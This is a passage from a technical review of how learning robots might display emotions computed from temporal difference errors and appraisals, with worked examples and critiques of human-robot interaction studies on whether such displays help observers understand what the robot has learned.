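Angelopoulos and colleagues do not compare their rule with the TDRL definitions on the same learning run. The comparison below, calculated for this report, puts the errors from the drinks example into their formulas for the step at the fridge.

| Trip | D | ΔTD | Certainty-based rule | TDRL |
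|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undefined | Undefined | None | Joy, 5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | High fear | Joy, 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.5 | High fear | Joy, 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.5 | Low hope | Joy, 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.5 | Low hope | Joy, 0.3125 |

Trip 1 has no result because the old estimate is 0 and there is no earlier error to compare with. On trip 3 the two approaches give opposite displays for the same update. The estimate rises from 3.75 to 4.375, so the TDRL robot shows joy. The rise is 17 per cent, which counts as uncertainty in the other robot, so that robot shows high fear. Both displays accurately reflect a number inside the learner, so Broekens and Chetouani's requirement does not settle what an expression should mean. The owner has to know whether the display is a reaction to the outcome or a measure of confidence.

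The intensity column shows a more serious problem, since ΔTD never moves. That is no accident of the example, as a short derivation, also original, makes clear. On the last step of a task with a fixed reward r, the error is TD = r − Q. After the update the estimate is Q + α × TD, so the next error is:

r − (Q + α × TD) = (1 − α) × TD

The error shrinks by the same proportion every time, so ΔTD always equals α, the learning rate. The intensity here therefore depends on a setting the designer chose before training, not on how certain the robot has become. With α at 0.5, the robot goes from high fear to low hope and stays there, although Angelopoulos and colleagues describe high hope as the state their agent reaches when it has learned. With α at 0.2, the same robot would show low fear at first and high hope from trip 6, when its estimate is only 3.69, so it would look more confident than the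 faster learner despite having a less accurate estimate.

Their robot learned from people's ratings, which can change between attempts, so its intensity will have varied more than this. The estimates for earlier steps also behave less regularly, because their targets change during learning. But the derivation does apply if a teacher always gives the same rating for a correct code.

Dividing by the old estimate also causes trouble. After the fridge is empty, its estimated value halves on every visit, from 4.84 to 2.42 to 1.21 and so on towards zero. The relative change is 50 per cent each time, so the robot would keep showing high fear even as it learns that the fridge is worthless. By contrast, distress under the TDRL definition would fade as the errors shrink. A designer could avoid the problem by dividing by a fixed number, such as the largest possible reward.

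The idea of showing certainty is better than the formula, since a TDRL display indicates only indirectly, by going blank, that the estimates have settled. But calling certainty "hope" could mislead people. The robot that always reaches the kitchen by the balcony has very stable estimates for that route, so it would look hopeful, and its owner would probably conclude that the route is good.

### Adding appraisals

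A prediction error alone can't distinguish situations that call for different help. Suppose the drinks robot gets nothing one time because the fridge is locked and another time because it grabbed an empty bottle. The errors could be equal, but the robot could do something about the bottle. Appraisal theories can separate the two cases because they also include how much power a person has over a situation.

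*Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen, 2023) expresses three appraisals of an event in terms of temporal difference updates. Goal relevance is whether the event matters for a goal, goal conduciveness is whether it helps or hinders that goal, and power is how far the individual can influence the outcome. The formalism does not depend on a particular task. Zhang, Hilpert, Broekens and Jokinen presented an integrated model of appraisal and RL at the 2024 CHI conference on human-computer interaction.

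This work weakens one of Broekens and Chetouani's reasons for preferring reward and value, which is that appraisals need processes from outside the learning model. At least some appraisals can be computed from the same updates as joy and distress, and others need only simple records. In their survey, Moerland and colleagues describe a model in which relevance is 1 / (1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal. For a robot two steps from the drink, relevance is 1/3, and at one step it rises to 1/2. Several models compute novelty from how rarely the robot has visited a state.

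If the robot's face showed novelty, the owner in the bedroom story could tell that the robot had hardly been in the bedroom before, whatever reward it found there. She could not tell this from the prediction error of a robot without curiosity.

The drawback of using appraisals is that researchers translate the same concept into quite different mathematics. In the survey, one model makes power high when the robot has often visited a state, another when a state of higher value is close by, a third when the robot's successes outnumber its failures, and a fourth when there are no obstacles around. A robot that had passed the balcony a hundred times would have high power under the visit count, even if the balcony door had just jammed. People would need to learn each robot's version, a problem that a common theory was supposed to remove.

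A more recent proposal gives up the error as the main source of affect. Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, object that models based on error signals often label a number as an emotional state without psychological grounding. Broekens is one of the four authors, so this is partly a criticism of his own line of work. Their agent's affect has two parts. One depends on the gap between its situation and its goal, and the other on its chance of closing the gap. For a single goal of importance v, a gap of size D and an estimated chance p of success, the simplest version is:

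- Affect before reaching the goal = −v × D + v × p
- Affect at the goal = v

In one simulation, an agent wants to throw a six. This goal has an importance of 1 and a starting gap of 5. The agent's affect is −5 before it can throw and rises to −5 + 1/6, or about −4.83, when it gets the chance. Throwing a six raises it to +1. In the version where near misses count, a five gives an affect of −1 and a one gives −5.

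Such an agent would be as pleased with its hundredth drink as with its first. An owner who expects a smile to mean success would find this agent easier to read than the TDRL robot, whose joy fades. But its display would reveal less about its learning, because learning affects the display only through p. In the dice example, p can raise affect by at most 1, while the gap can lower it by up to 5. The model has so far produced simulated patterns, which Hilpert and colleagues intend to compare with people's reported affect.

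### Noisy estimates and finished policies

All the examples above are tabular. Robots with cameras or many joints usually need a neural network to estimate value, as the medicine-pushing arm did. A network shares its parameters between situations, so an update in the hallway can change the estimate for the fridge. Suppose the robot has mastered the drinks task but its estimate for the fridge still varies between 4.5 and 5.5. With a reward of 5, its errors vary between +0.5 and −0.5, so its face alternates between mild joy and mild distress. A threshold high enough to hide these changes would also hide the real joy of 0.3125 on trip 5.

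Hope and fear are probably more vulnerable to noisy predictions. The 2016 model takes the best and worst of many imagined futures, and the more of these a robot samples, the more likely it is that one looks very good or very bad by chance. Moerland and colleagues tested the model only with tables. They expected the method to carry over to neural networks in principle but left the test to future work.

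Broekens and Chetouani limit their proposal to methods that estimate values, as distinct from policy search, which adjusts the policy directly. A robot that learned purely by policy search would have no prediction error to display, so it would need a separate value estimate just to generate its facial expressions.

The same applies to a robot that a manufacturer trains in advance and delivers with only a fixed policy. If it also comes with its value estimates and can still detect rewards in its new home, it can go on calculating errors after learning has stopped. In a predictable flat that matches its training, these errors will all be close to zero, so it will have no emotion to display. Where outcomes involve chance, some errors will remain. Moerland and colleagues point out that an agent with converged estimates can still be happy or unhappy about how a particular attempt turns out. Even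 with nothing left to learn, the robot with the full glass would show a joy of 1 after each success and a distress of −9 after each spill.

Prediction errors also occur when the home differs from the training environment, and displaying them could mislead the owner. Suppose the manufacturer stopped the drinks robot's learning after trip 5 and the new owner keeps her fridge empty. A robot that was still learning would show distress of −4.84, then −2.42, then −1.21, as its estimate fell. The robot that has stopped learning would show −4.84 every time. The two look the same on the first day, so an owner who has learned that distress means the robot is correcting a mistake will expect a correction that this robot can't make.

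## Displaying the emotion through face, movement, light and voice

When the drinks robot finds the fridge empty, its software stores the label "distress" and the number −4.84. The owner can't perceive this until a designer connects the number to a face, a posture, a lamp or a loudspeaker. The designer has to decide how large an error must be before the robot reacts, how strongly it reacts, how long the reaction lasts and what it looks like. Broekens and Chetouani leave most of these decisions open, and suggest that a robot may have to express something different from what its emotion model computes.

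### How large, how strong, how long

A robot that reacted to every error would rarely be still, because small errors continue long after its estimates have become good. Reacting only to errors above a threshold prevents this, but its effect depends on the size of the rewards. In the drinks example, the error at the fridge halves on every trip. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would show joy on the first five trips if the reward were 5, on the first nine if it were 100, and on none if it were 0.1, although it would learn at the same speed in all three cases.

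In unpublished work, Broekens normalised the error before showing it on a simple iconic face, so that the size of the rewards did not affect the strength of the expression. Normalising requires a reference value. The largest possible reward works well if the designer knows it. Otherwise, the robot can use its largest error so far, but one big early error would then make every later expression faint.

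Timing is harder because an update takes an instant, whereas a natural expression starts slightly after the event, builds up, holds and fades. Broekens and Chetouani call the mapping from one to the other an open question. On the trip to the empty fridge, the robot has a small positive error at the kitchen door and a large negative one a moment later. If the smile from the door lasts too long, the owner sees the robot smiling at an empty shelf. If it is very short, she may miss it. A slow face does help when the robot's estimates are noisy, because errors that alternate between +0.5 and −0.5 would average out to a nearly neutral expression instead of a flicker.

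Broekens and Chetouani propose showing joy and fear with their usual expressions, distress as sadness, and hope as positive surprise. Hope and fear would both have wide eyes and an open mouth, and the corners of the mouth would distinguish them. People often confuse fear with surprise, but Broekens and Chetouani expect no such confusion here because their theory does not count neutral surprise as an emotion. This is unconvincing, because an owner who sees wide eyes and an open mouth does not know that the robot never shows neutral surprise.

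They are less sure about distress, and suggest that frustration may be a better expression when the negative errors continue. That seems sensible, since a sad face suggests a loss, while a frustrated one suggests that something is still in the way. The robot would need to remember its recent errors to make the switch. If its face turned from sad to frustrated when the errors failed to shrink, its owner could tell whether it had stopped learning or was still correcting its estimate.

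### Four robots

Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, divided the information between the robot's gaze, hand and face, so an observer did not have to work it all out from one expression. The robot, a child-sized humanoid called iCub, had to learn to point at balls on a table in a set order. It looked at the ball it had chosen before pointing, which indicated its next action. When it was uncertain, it first moved its hand about in mid-air as if thinking. Its face reacted to a positive, negative or neutral temporal difference error, showing how the result compared with its estimate.

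Angelopoulos and colleagues used Pepper, a humanoid with a tablet on its chest, for their code-guessing game. In a related study with iCub, people had mistaken the robot's facial expressions for reactions to their feedback, so Pepper had separate displays for its certainty and its reactions to feedback. It pointed at a ball strongly and very fast when its hope was high, and wavered when it was afraid. After the teacher's rating, it either opened its posture and made a joyful sound or hunched forward and made a discouraged one. Its coloured lights and tablet were meant to make the emotions easier to recognise.

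How strongly Pepper shows joy or sadness depends on the relative change in the teacher's rating. If the teacher gives 1 and then 2, the rating has doubled and Pepper takes its most open posture. A teacher who keeps giving the maximum of 3 sees only the slightest display of joy, because the rating hasn't changed, and may conclude that the praise has stopped working.

NAO, a small humanoid, cannot move its face, so Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, used poses and spoken phrases. The robot had to learn to turn its eyes red, green or blue on request. It showed an emotion only if the error, real or anticipated, was above 0.2 or below -0.2. This threshold was meant to stop the displays as learning converged. The displays did not vary in intensity. If the drinks robot used this method, it would say "Hooray" in the same way for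 an error of 5 and for one of 0.3, so its owner would not see its joy fade and would notice only when the displays stopped.

NAO showed joy or distress straight after an update, and hope or fear just before it asked for the next colour. After a wrong colour, it could therefore say "How unfortunate" and then "Oh no, it will go wrong". The first remark is about the mistake it has just made and the second about one it might make next, but a teacher could easily think both were about the same mistake. In one version, the robot also named the colour it was hoping for or afraid of, which is the kind of explanation Moerland and colleagues considered necessary for hope and fear. However, it expressed only the largest error it anticipated, so if it anticipated −0.6 for blue and +0.5 for red, the teacher would learn only about blue.

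The fourth robot, Furhat, is a head with a projected face. In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues had it react to its errors with facial expressions, spoken remarks they call inner speech, or a mixture of the two.

| Robot | Before or during an action | After an action | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCub | Gaze at the chosen ball, with a hesitant hand if uncertain | Face | Only positive, negative or neutral |
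| Pepper | Firm or wavering pointing | Posture and sound, in response to the teacher's rating | Three levels |
| NAO | Pose and phrase for hope or fear | Pose and phrase for joy or distress | On or off |
| Furhat | No separate display of the next action | Face, sentence or a mixture | Several levels, depending on the size of the error |

### An ordinary first move

Furhat's task was a simplified version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The robot had to move two cubes between three pillars, one cube at a time, until they were where the observer wanted them. It received a reward of 1 for finishing, −0.001 for each step and −1 for exceeding the maximum number of steps. The size of each temporal difference error determined the robot's reaction.

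| Temporal difference error | One of the sentences | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | "WOW, exploring is good for me." | Elation |
| Above 0.1, up to 1 | "I am doing great." | Strong surprise or happiness |
| Above 0.00001, up to 0.1 | "I am learning." | Medium surprise or happiness |
| Above 0.000000001, up to 0.00001 | "I am getting better." | Slight surprise or happiness |
| From 0 to 0.000000001 | "I am learning in baby steps." | Confidence |
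| From −0.0009 to just below 0 | "I could have made a better choice." | Slight disgust or sadness |
| From −0.001 to just below −0.0009 | "This is not good." | Medium disgust or sadness |
| From −1 to just below −0.001 | "This move was even worse." | Strong disgust or sadness |
| Below −1 | "From all these mistakes, I should have learned something." | Anger |

Angelopoulos and colleagues do not work through a run of learning with this table. The calculations that follow are this report's own. Suppose all the robot's value estimates are still zero and it makes an ordinary first move, one that does not finish the puzzle. With γ as the discount factor, the error is:

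TD = −0.001 + γ × 0 − 0 = −0.001

The robot therefore shows medium disgust or sadness, or says "This is not good," even if the move has just put the first cube on the right pillar. An observer would conclude that the robot had made a bad move and knew it, but the robot has only received the fixed penalty for moving and has not yet evaluated the move itself.

The robot's expression then becomes less negative, which is equally misleading because the robot still hasn't learned where the cubes belong. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for the starting position drops to −0.0005. If the robot later leaves that position for one whose estimate is still zero, the error is −0.001 − (−0.0005) = −0.0005, and the robot looks only slightly disgusted or sad.

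A tiny difference in the estimate can also change how the robot reacts to success. If the estimate for the position before the last move is still zero, finishing the puzzle gives an error of 1 and the robot says something like "I am doing great." If that estimate has dropped to −0.0005, the error is 1.0005 and the robot expresses elation.

Suppose the robot then always finishes from the same position, so the error for the last move halves each time. Furhat would look strongly happy or surprised on the first four successes, moderately so on the next 13 and slightly so on the 13 after that. It would show confidence from the 31st. A robot with NAO's threshold would stop reacting after the third success. Someone watching Furhat might think the robot needed 30 successes to learn the last move, while someone watching the other robot might think it needed three, although the learning process was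 the same.

Furhat's expressions take a long time to fade because they follow a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the error. Angelopoulos and colleagues justify the scale with Weber's law, which says that people notice changes in proportion to what is already there. The law supports making expressions grow more slowly than errors, but it does not justify reacting to an error of a millionth. The table's negative ranges are also uneven. The medium range is only 0.0001 wide and ends exactly at the step cost, so early in training a medium negative face mostly means that the robot has moved. The table has no neutral reaction. Showing a neutral face for any error no larger than the step cost would fix the problem with the first move.

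Angelopoulos and colleagues also made the robot alternate between disgust and sadness within the same error range, and between surprise and happiness, to avoid monotony and make its reactions more nuanced. They describe disgust as aversion to the robot's own performance and sadness as regret. But the error does not determine which of the two appears, so an observer who looks for a reason behind the change will infer one that does not exist. The sentences pose a similar problem. The robot says "I am learning in baby steps" at an error of at most a billionth when it only speaks, but at an error of up to a tenth in the mixed version.

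### Do people recognise the emotion?

An emotional display can only help if people recognise the expression. In an online study, 28 people rated the Pepper robot's colours, icons, movements and gestures for the emotion and intention they perceived. Angelopoulos and colleagues then based their display on the results.

Pepper's emotional displays also drew on *Multimodal Expression of Artificial Emotion in Social Robots* (Löffler, Schmidt and Tscharn, 2018), which tested colour, motion and sound with 33 people. Joy came across best through colour and motion, sadness through sound, fear through motion and anger through colour. Colour combined with motion gave the best results for the effort. Pepper's wavering hand for fear and its discouraged sound for sadness fit these findings. The study did not test hope, so it does not directly support using fast, firm pointing to show it. Most people would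 probably read the gesture as confidence, which is what it stands for on Pepper.

More recent work shows that a robot does not need a face to convey an emotion. In the bachelor's thesis *Optimizing Multimodal Emotion Expression for an Appearance-Constrained Robot*, which Broekens and Hilpert supervised, Koppers (2025) used light, sound and movement to express joy, sadness, anger and fear on mBot, a small wheeled robot. In an online study, people recognised three of the four emotions above chance. This is encouraging for robots without faces, such as vacuum cleaners and robot arms, but above-chance recognition is a low standard when a teacher will act on the emotion they recognise.

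Nikola, an android that looks like a child, is at the other extreme, with 29 actuators for its face alone. In *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions*, Fujii, Ishi and colleagues (2025) gave it 63 expressions and showed photos of them to 121 people online. On average, 82.5 per cent of raters judged an expression appropriate for its label. The lowest figure was 40 per cent, for hunger. Only four to seven people rated each expression, so the figures for single expressions are rough. Judging whether a face suits a label is also easier than naming the emotion without help. In the group's earlier work, people who saw Nikola's expressions without context mistook some for other emotions.

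Some mistakes in reading emotions would matter more than others to someone watching a learning robot. Ghafurian et al. (2022) describe a video test of an abstract agent in which people recognised most emotions, anger most easily, but often confused fear with sadness. If a robot shows distress as sadness, as Broekens and Chetouani propose, sadness would mean that a bad result has already happened, while fear would mean that the robot anticipates one. A teacher who mistook fear for sadness might comfort the robot when she could still stop it. Ghafurian et al. also mention a study in which people recognised most expressions better from video than from still images, so Nikola's photos may understate how well people can read its moving face.

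Context also changes what people see. Fujii and colleagues cite psychological research in which a face that looked angry on its own seemed afraid in a frightening situation, and one that looked sad seemed disgusted in a disgusting one. People read emotions into neutral faces too. This is a problem for displays based on prediction errors, where a blank face is supposed to mean that the result matched the estimate. If the drinks robot has learned that the fridge is always empty and looks at the bare shelf without expression, its owner may well see disappointment.

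Fischer, Jung and colleagues argue in *Emotion Expression in HRI* that researchers in human-robot interaction should pay more attention to the social functions of emotional displays, because their meaning depends on the situation and the culture. In recognition tests, people usually have to name the emotion a robot is showing but not say what it is about, which varies among these robots. Pepper shows sadness when the teacher has just given a negative rating, which the teacher already knows. A robot that follows Broekens and Chetouani's proposal shows sadness when a result is worse than it estimated. Furhat can show sadness after making a perfectly good first move. A person could recognize the sadness on all three and still be wrong about whether the robot needs help.

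## Whether observers understand the robot better

A person can recognise a robot's sad face and still not know whether the robot needs help. To test whether a display improves understanding, researchers have to ask people questions with right answers, such as which ball the robot is about to choose or whether it has finished learning. They also need a comparison group that watches the robot without the display. The experiments with iCub, Pepper and Furhat each partly meet these requirements.

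### Feedback that starts with a glance

Matarese and Sciutti had 23 people, aged about 27 on average, teach iCub a sequence of balls that the experimenter had chosen in advance. Each person sat across a table from the robot, with five balls in a row between them, and gave feedback with a joystick. They could push it at any moment, to any value from −100 to +100, so the researchers could see when they reacted and how strongly.

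Everyone took part in two sessions. In the mechanical session, the robot only pointed at the balls. In the expressive session, it also showed its next choice with its gaze, its uncertainty with hesitant hand movements and its prediction errors with facial expressions.

With the mechanical robot, people began giving feedback about halfway through the pointing movement, on average, and gave most of it at the end. With the expressive robot, they began while it was still looking at the ball and were giving clear feedback by the time its arm started to point, so they evidently knew which ball it had chosen. Of the four meanings of transparency, this measures whether people can tell what the robot will do next.

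It doesn't measure the other three. A lamp lighting up beside the chosen ball would presumably have had the same effect without being an emotional display. Matarese and Sciutti acknowledge that gaze played the main role, and conclude that it was enough for people to understand the robot's intentions. In their abstract they go further and treat the robot's emotional response as sufficient for transparency. The timing of the feedback supports only the claim about gaze.

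The hesitant hand had a less welcome effect. People gave negative feedback while it moved about, slight if the robot then chose the right ball and stronger if it then chose a wrong one. The researchers suspect that people noticed the robot needed help and wanted to tell it something. They may be right, but the robot had not yet looked or pointed at a ball, so there was no choice yet for people to judge. It is therefore also puzzling that the feedback differed with the choice that followed. Perhaps the hand was already drifting towards a ball, or people were still reacting to the previous one. When the robot then looked at a wrong ball, the feedback seemed to pause, as if people had become uncertain too.

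In *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues (2021) found that people understood the learning process better when the robot was expressive. The robot's movement revealed more about its internal state than its face did, and its gaze worked well for showing what it would do next. Hesitant movement sometimes led people to misinterpret the robot's action, so they conclude that a designer has to balance showing uncertainty against keeping the robot's goal clear. They also report that there is a reliable window of time in which the robot can register feedback as a reward.

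In a more recent study, *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), people watch clips of a robot arm that moves in a confident, curious, hesitant or fearful way. They describe its state in their own words before they see any answers to choose from, because a list containing the word "hesitant" can suggest an interpretation they would not have thought of. They can also answer that the movement expresses nothing. With iCub, the same open question could have distinguished people who saw doubt from people who saw a clumsy attempt to point.

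### Why iCub's face added little

The way iCub learned probably helps to explain why its face was less informative than its movement. The person's feedback served as the robot's reward. In the simplest case, where no later reward follows, the error is therefore:

TD = feedback − estimate

The table gives some invented values, with feedback on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Robot's estimate | Person's feedback | Error | Face |
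|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | Positive |
| 0.2 | −1 | −1.2 | Negative |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | Negative |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | Positive |

In the first two rows, the robot looks pleased after praise and displeased after criticism, so the teacher learns almost nothing. In the third row, the robot looks displeased after praise because the praise was fainter than it had estimated. In the fourth, it looks pleased after criticism because it had estimated something worse. These last two expressions tell the teacher what the robot had estimated beforehand. But Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that people took iCub's expressions for reactions to their feedback. Someone who reads the face this way will understand the first two rows but find the other two confusing.

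This is less of a problem for a robot that gets its reward from the task. If the drinks robot shows distress at finding an empty fridge, its owner learns something new, because she had not just told it that the fridge was empty.

### Three signals in one package

The iCub experiment cannot show how much each signal contributed, because the mechanical session removed the gaze, the hesitation and the face together. The difference between the two sessions is:

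Expressive − mechanical = gaze + hesitation + face + effects of combining them

Suppose people rate the expressive robot one point higher, on average, than the inexpressive one. The gaze might account for the whole point, or the face might add 1.5 points and the hesitation subtract 0.5. Researchers can't tell which from the two averages alone. To separate the effects of all three signals, they would need eight versions of the robot, one for each combination of present and absent signals. Four versions would be enough to separate the effects of the gaze and the face.

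It is easier to tell what changed the timing of the feedback than what changed the ratings. The face reacted to the outcome of an action, so it cannot explain feedback that people were already giving while the robot looked at the ball. People also started giving decisive feedback during the look whether or not the robot had hesitated first, apart from the pause when an uncertain robot chose wrongly. It therefore seems reasonable to credit the gaze with the earlier feedback, although the experiment did not test the gaze on its own. Matarese and Sciutti do not report the order of the sessions, so if most people met the expressive robot second, some of their speed could have come from practice.

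People rated the expressive robot higher for anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability, three of the five scales in the standard Godspeed questionnaire. The researchers report no significant difference on the other two, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The evidence for likeability is also weak, because its p-value of 0.037 is above the 0.01 threshold that a strict correction for testing five scales would set. Ratings of the robot's ability to feel pleasure and joy rose too. None of these items measured whether people knew what the robot had learned or why it had chosen a ball, so the higher ratings are not evidence of better understanding.

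In their Pepper study, Angelopoulos and colleagues compared two versions of the robot. Both reacted to the teacher's rating, and the only difference was that one also displayed its certainty while it pointed. Fourteen people taught each version.

| | Reactions only | Reactions and certainty | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who believed the robot learned from their feedback | 50% | 75% | 0.18 |
| People who thought the robot understood what to do next | 64% | 78% | 0.65 |
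| How well the robot met expectations, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.07 |

All three results favour the version that showed certainty, but none is statistically significant. With groups of 14, a difference must be slightly larger than one standard deviation for a t-test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The results are therefore consistent with either a useful effect or no effect. Angelopoulos and colleagues call their results preliminary and describe the increase in transparency as slight.

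The questions come closest to measuring how far the robot has learned, but they are also weak because they ask only for people's beliefs. Pepper did learn from the ratings, so "yes" was the right answer even from someone who would have said yes about any robot. A stricter test would include a robot that ignored the ratings and check whether people noticed. The experiments by Ho and colleagues show that people might not, since none of the trainers rated the scripted dog as completely unresponsive.

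### A button for "it has learned"

Angelopoulos and colleagues recruited 108 people aged 18 to 72 for the Furhat study, about 70% of whom had never interacted with a robot. Each person chose a target arrangement for the two cubes and watched the robot over a video call, with a screen showing the target and the robot's latest move. They had to press a stop button when they believed the robot had learned the shortest path from its starting arrangement to the target. The robot spoke to one group of 36, reacted with facial expressions for another, and used a mixture of both with the third.

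This procedure measures whether people can tell that the robot has finished. This is a good question because researchers can check the answer against the robot's value estimates. Angelopoulos and colleagues predicted that speech would be more transparent than facial expressions, and that the mixture would be the most transparent and the best liked.

People who heard the robot speak pressed the button after fewer rounds than people who saw its expressions (p = 0.046). The researchers concluded that speech was more transparent. However, the gap between when people pressed the button and when the robot's estimates converged did not differ significantly between the groups.

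The gap is what matters. Here are three invented observers:

| Observer | Robot converges in round | Observer stops in round | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Carla | 6 | 7 | +1 |

Anna and Ben stop in the same round, but Ben's robot is still learning when he accepts it. Carla stops three rounds later than Ben but judges her robot more accurately than he judges his. If the three were ranked only by when they stopped, Ben would tie with Anna and Carla would come last.

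Since the stopping round is the convergence round plus the gap, the difference between two groups breaks down in the same way:

Difference in stopping = difference in convergence + difference in gap

If the average gap was the same in both groups, the people who heard speech stopped earlier because their robots had finished earlier. This could have happened by chance, as the robots started from random arrangements, explored at random and had targets that their observers picked. Angelopoulos and colleagues do not report when the robots converged in each group, so readers cannot check this. They could have avoided the problem by showing all three groups a recording of the same learning run, with only the display changed.

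An average gap can also be zero when everyone is wrong, for example if half the people in a group stop three rounds too early and half stop three rounds too late. The average size of the gap, ignoring direction, would be three rounds. The researchers do not say which of these averages they compared. They write that people pressed the button as soon as the robot had learned, but they do not say how many people did so.

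The statistical evidence is not strong for or against an effect. The result for stopping times comes from one of three possible pairwise comparisons, and a strict correction for all three would require a p-value below about 0.017. For the gap, the researchers state that their sample gave them 80 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, but with two groups of 36, the smallest effect detectable at that power should be about 0.67 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference in how well people judged the robot.

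The robot's sentences may also have encouraged people to stop early. Furhat's most enthusiastic remarks followed large positive errors, and its more modest ones came when its estimates needed almost no correction. Someone who took the remarks at face value would have been most tempted to press the button after the robot's first success, when its estimates were least settled. The researchers could test this by checking what each person heard just before pressing.

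A larger problem is that every group saw or heard a display. Without a silent, expressionless Furhat for comparison, the study can rank the three displays but not show that any of them helped. A silent robot might well have been just as easy to understand on this task. If either cube can move to any pillar at any time, as the description implies, the shortest solution never takes more than two moves, so an observer could easily see when the robot had found it. A robot choosing at random would solve a two-move puzzle that quickly about one time in eight, so a single quick solution could be luck, but two or three in a row would convince most people that the robot had learned.

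People who counted moves could also have pressed the button at the right moment according to the instructions and still been judged too early. The instructions were about the shortest path, but the researchers compared the answers with the convergence of the value estimates, which can come later.

Combining speech and expressions did not add the transparency the researchers had predicted. People rated the robot that used both as warmer than the speech-only robot (p = 0.027), and the expression-only robot as more awkward than the speech-only robot (p = 0.037). Ratings of safety, comfort and reliability did not differ.

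### Pointing and screens

Emotional displays also have to be compared with plainer ways of showing what a robot has learned. Hirschmanner, Gross and colleagues (2021) tested two of these in *Investigating Transparency Methods in a Robot Word-Learning System*, using a Pepper robot that learned words. A person described their actions while moving objects on a table, and the robot matched words to objects and actions by how often they occurred together. Although this is not reinforcement learning, the teacher has a similar problem, because they cannot see what the robot knows.

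The researchers compared three versions of the robot. The basic version had no extra signals. The second looked and pointed at objects to ask for more information or to announce a word it had learned. The third used its tablet to display its vocabulary and the words its speech recognition had picked up. Summarizing the study later in *Robot Learning from Humans in Everyday Life Scenarios*, Hirschmanner and Vincze (2022) report that 32 people took part and that performance did not differ significantly between the versions. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the extra signals did not significantly increase transparency either.

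People who knew more about the state of the system felt more in control and thought the robot had learned more successfully. This is a correlation, so their knowledge may not be the reason. More attentive people may have both learned more about the robot and taught it more confidently. People interacted more with the pointing robot, which may keep them engaged but also adds noise to what the robot learns from.

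These results are a reason to expect less from facial expressions. A list of learned words shows a teacher exactly how far the robot has got, which a smile can't do. If the list made no measurable difference with 32 people, a study would probably need many more participants to detect the effect of an expression. However, the list may have been at a disadvantage, because a teacher who is moving objects has to look away from them to read a screen, but can notice a change in the robot's posture or hear a sound without stopping. Habibian and colleagues make this argument about screens in general. They also describe an experiment in which people spotted a robot's wrong movements equally well on a screen and in an augmented-reality headset, but preferred the headset.

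Bagheri and colleagues, discussed below, describe an earlier robot that showed how certain it was with gestures but no emotion. People taught it the names of four objects and then asked whether it remembered them. The robot nodded for a certain yes, shook its head for a certain no, shrugged if it didn't know, and mixed these gestures for the cases in between. A shrug has an advantage here because most people already take it to mean "I don't know", while a fearful face could make them look for a danger.

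### Explanations

People can't tell from a nod or a smile why a robot chose an action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) generated written explanations from decision trees, which represent a policy as a series of simple tests. For the drinks robot, part of the tree might be "if you have no drink and are in the hallway, go to the kitchen". According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the results showed a positive effect on transparency, although only in simulated environments.

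Such a rule helps to explain the robot's present choice and predict its next one, but it does not show how likely the rule is to change. A policy that is about to change can produce the same decision tree as one that has stayed the same for a thousand trips, but their prediction errors would differ. A teacher could therefore use error displays alongside decision trees.

People do not necessarily prefer the form of explanation that helps them most. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, people found explanations in ordinary language significantly more usable, but predicted the agent's behaviour better with a decision tree. The results also depended on their experience with computer science and on whether they had seen the agent crash. Ratings alone would have favoured the less informative explanation. Studies of emotional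 displays rely heavily on ratings, so they risk recommending displays that people rate highly but that help them less.

Bagheri, De Winter and Vanderborght (2022), in *Transparent Interaction Based Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave people a task that depended on understanding what a robot did not know. The robot, an arm shown on video, had to assemble a toy from nine parts in an order that satisfied 16 rules, such as fitting the square pegs before the separator. It got stuck because the researchers had withheld five of the rules. People taught it the missing rules by choosing each time from three options, one of which was correct.

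While the robot worked, people could press a button labelled "Why did you select this object?" Half of them got a list of the parts the robot could place next. The others only read, "I am programmed to select this object." A person who knew the finished toy could use the informative answers to work out which rule the robot was missing, for example if the list included the separator before the square pegs were in place.

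Of the 21 people who received informative answers, 18 taught the robot every missing rule without a mistake, compared with 9 of the 21 others. Bagheri and colleagues do not report a statistical test for these counts, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.009. Guesswork cannot explain the result either, because someone choosing at random would be correct three times in a row only once in 27 attempts. The researchers discarded 29 of the original 71 sessions, including those of people who never pressed the button, so the benefit applies to people who ask a robot for explanations.

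This is a much clearer gain in understanding than any study of emotional displays has reported. It concerns how far the robot has learned, specifically which rules it lacks. People could have learned from an unhappy expression that something had gone wrong, but not that the separator was the problem. But the robot could generate its explanations only after it had learned the task with the rules it had. Bagheri and colleagues leave explanations during learning to future work, whereas a prediction error is available from the first step.

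### Ratings that depend on the comparison

Twice as many people succeeded with the informative explanations, but the two groups' ratings were almost the same, with no significant difference in satisfaction with the explanations (p = 0.50) or in trust. Bagheri and colleagues suspected this was because people had nothing to compare their robot with, so they ran a second experiment in which 25 new people saw both kinds of explanation side by side. These people rated the informative explanations significantly higher for satisfaction and trust (both p < 0.001).

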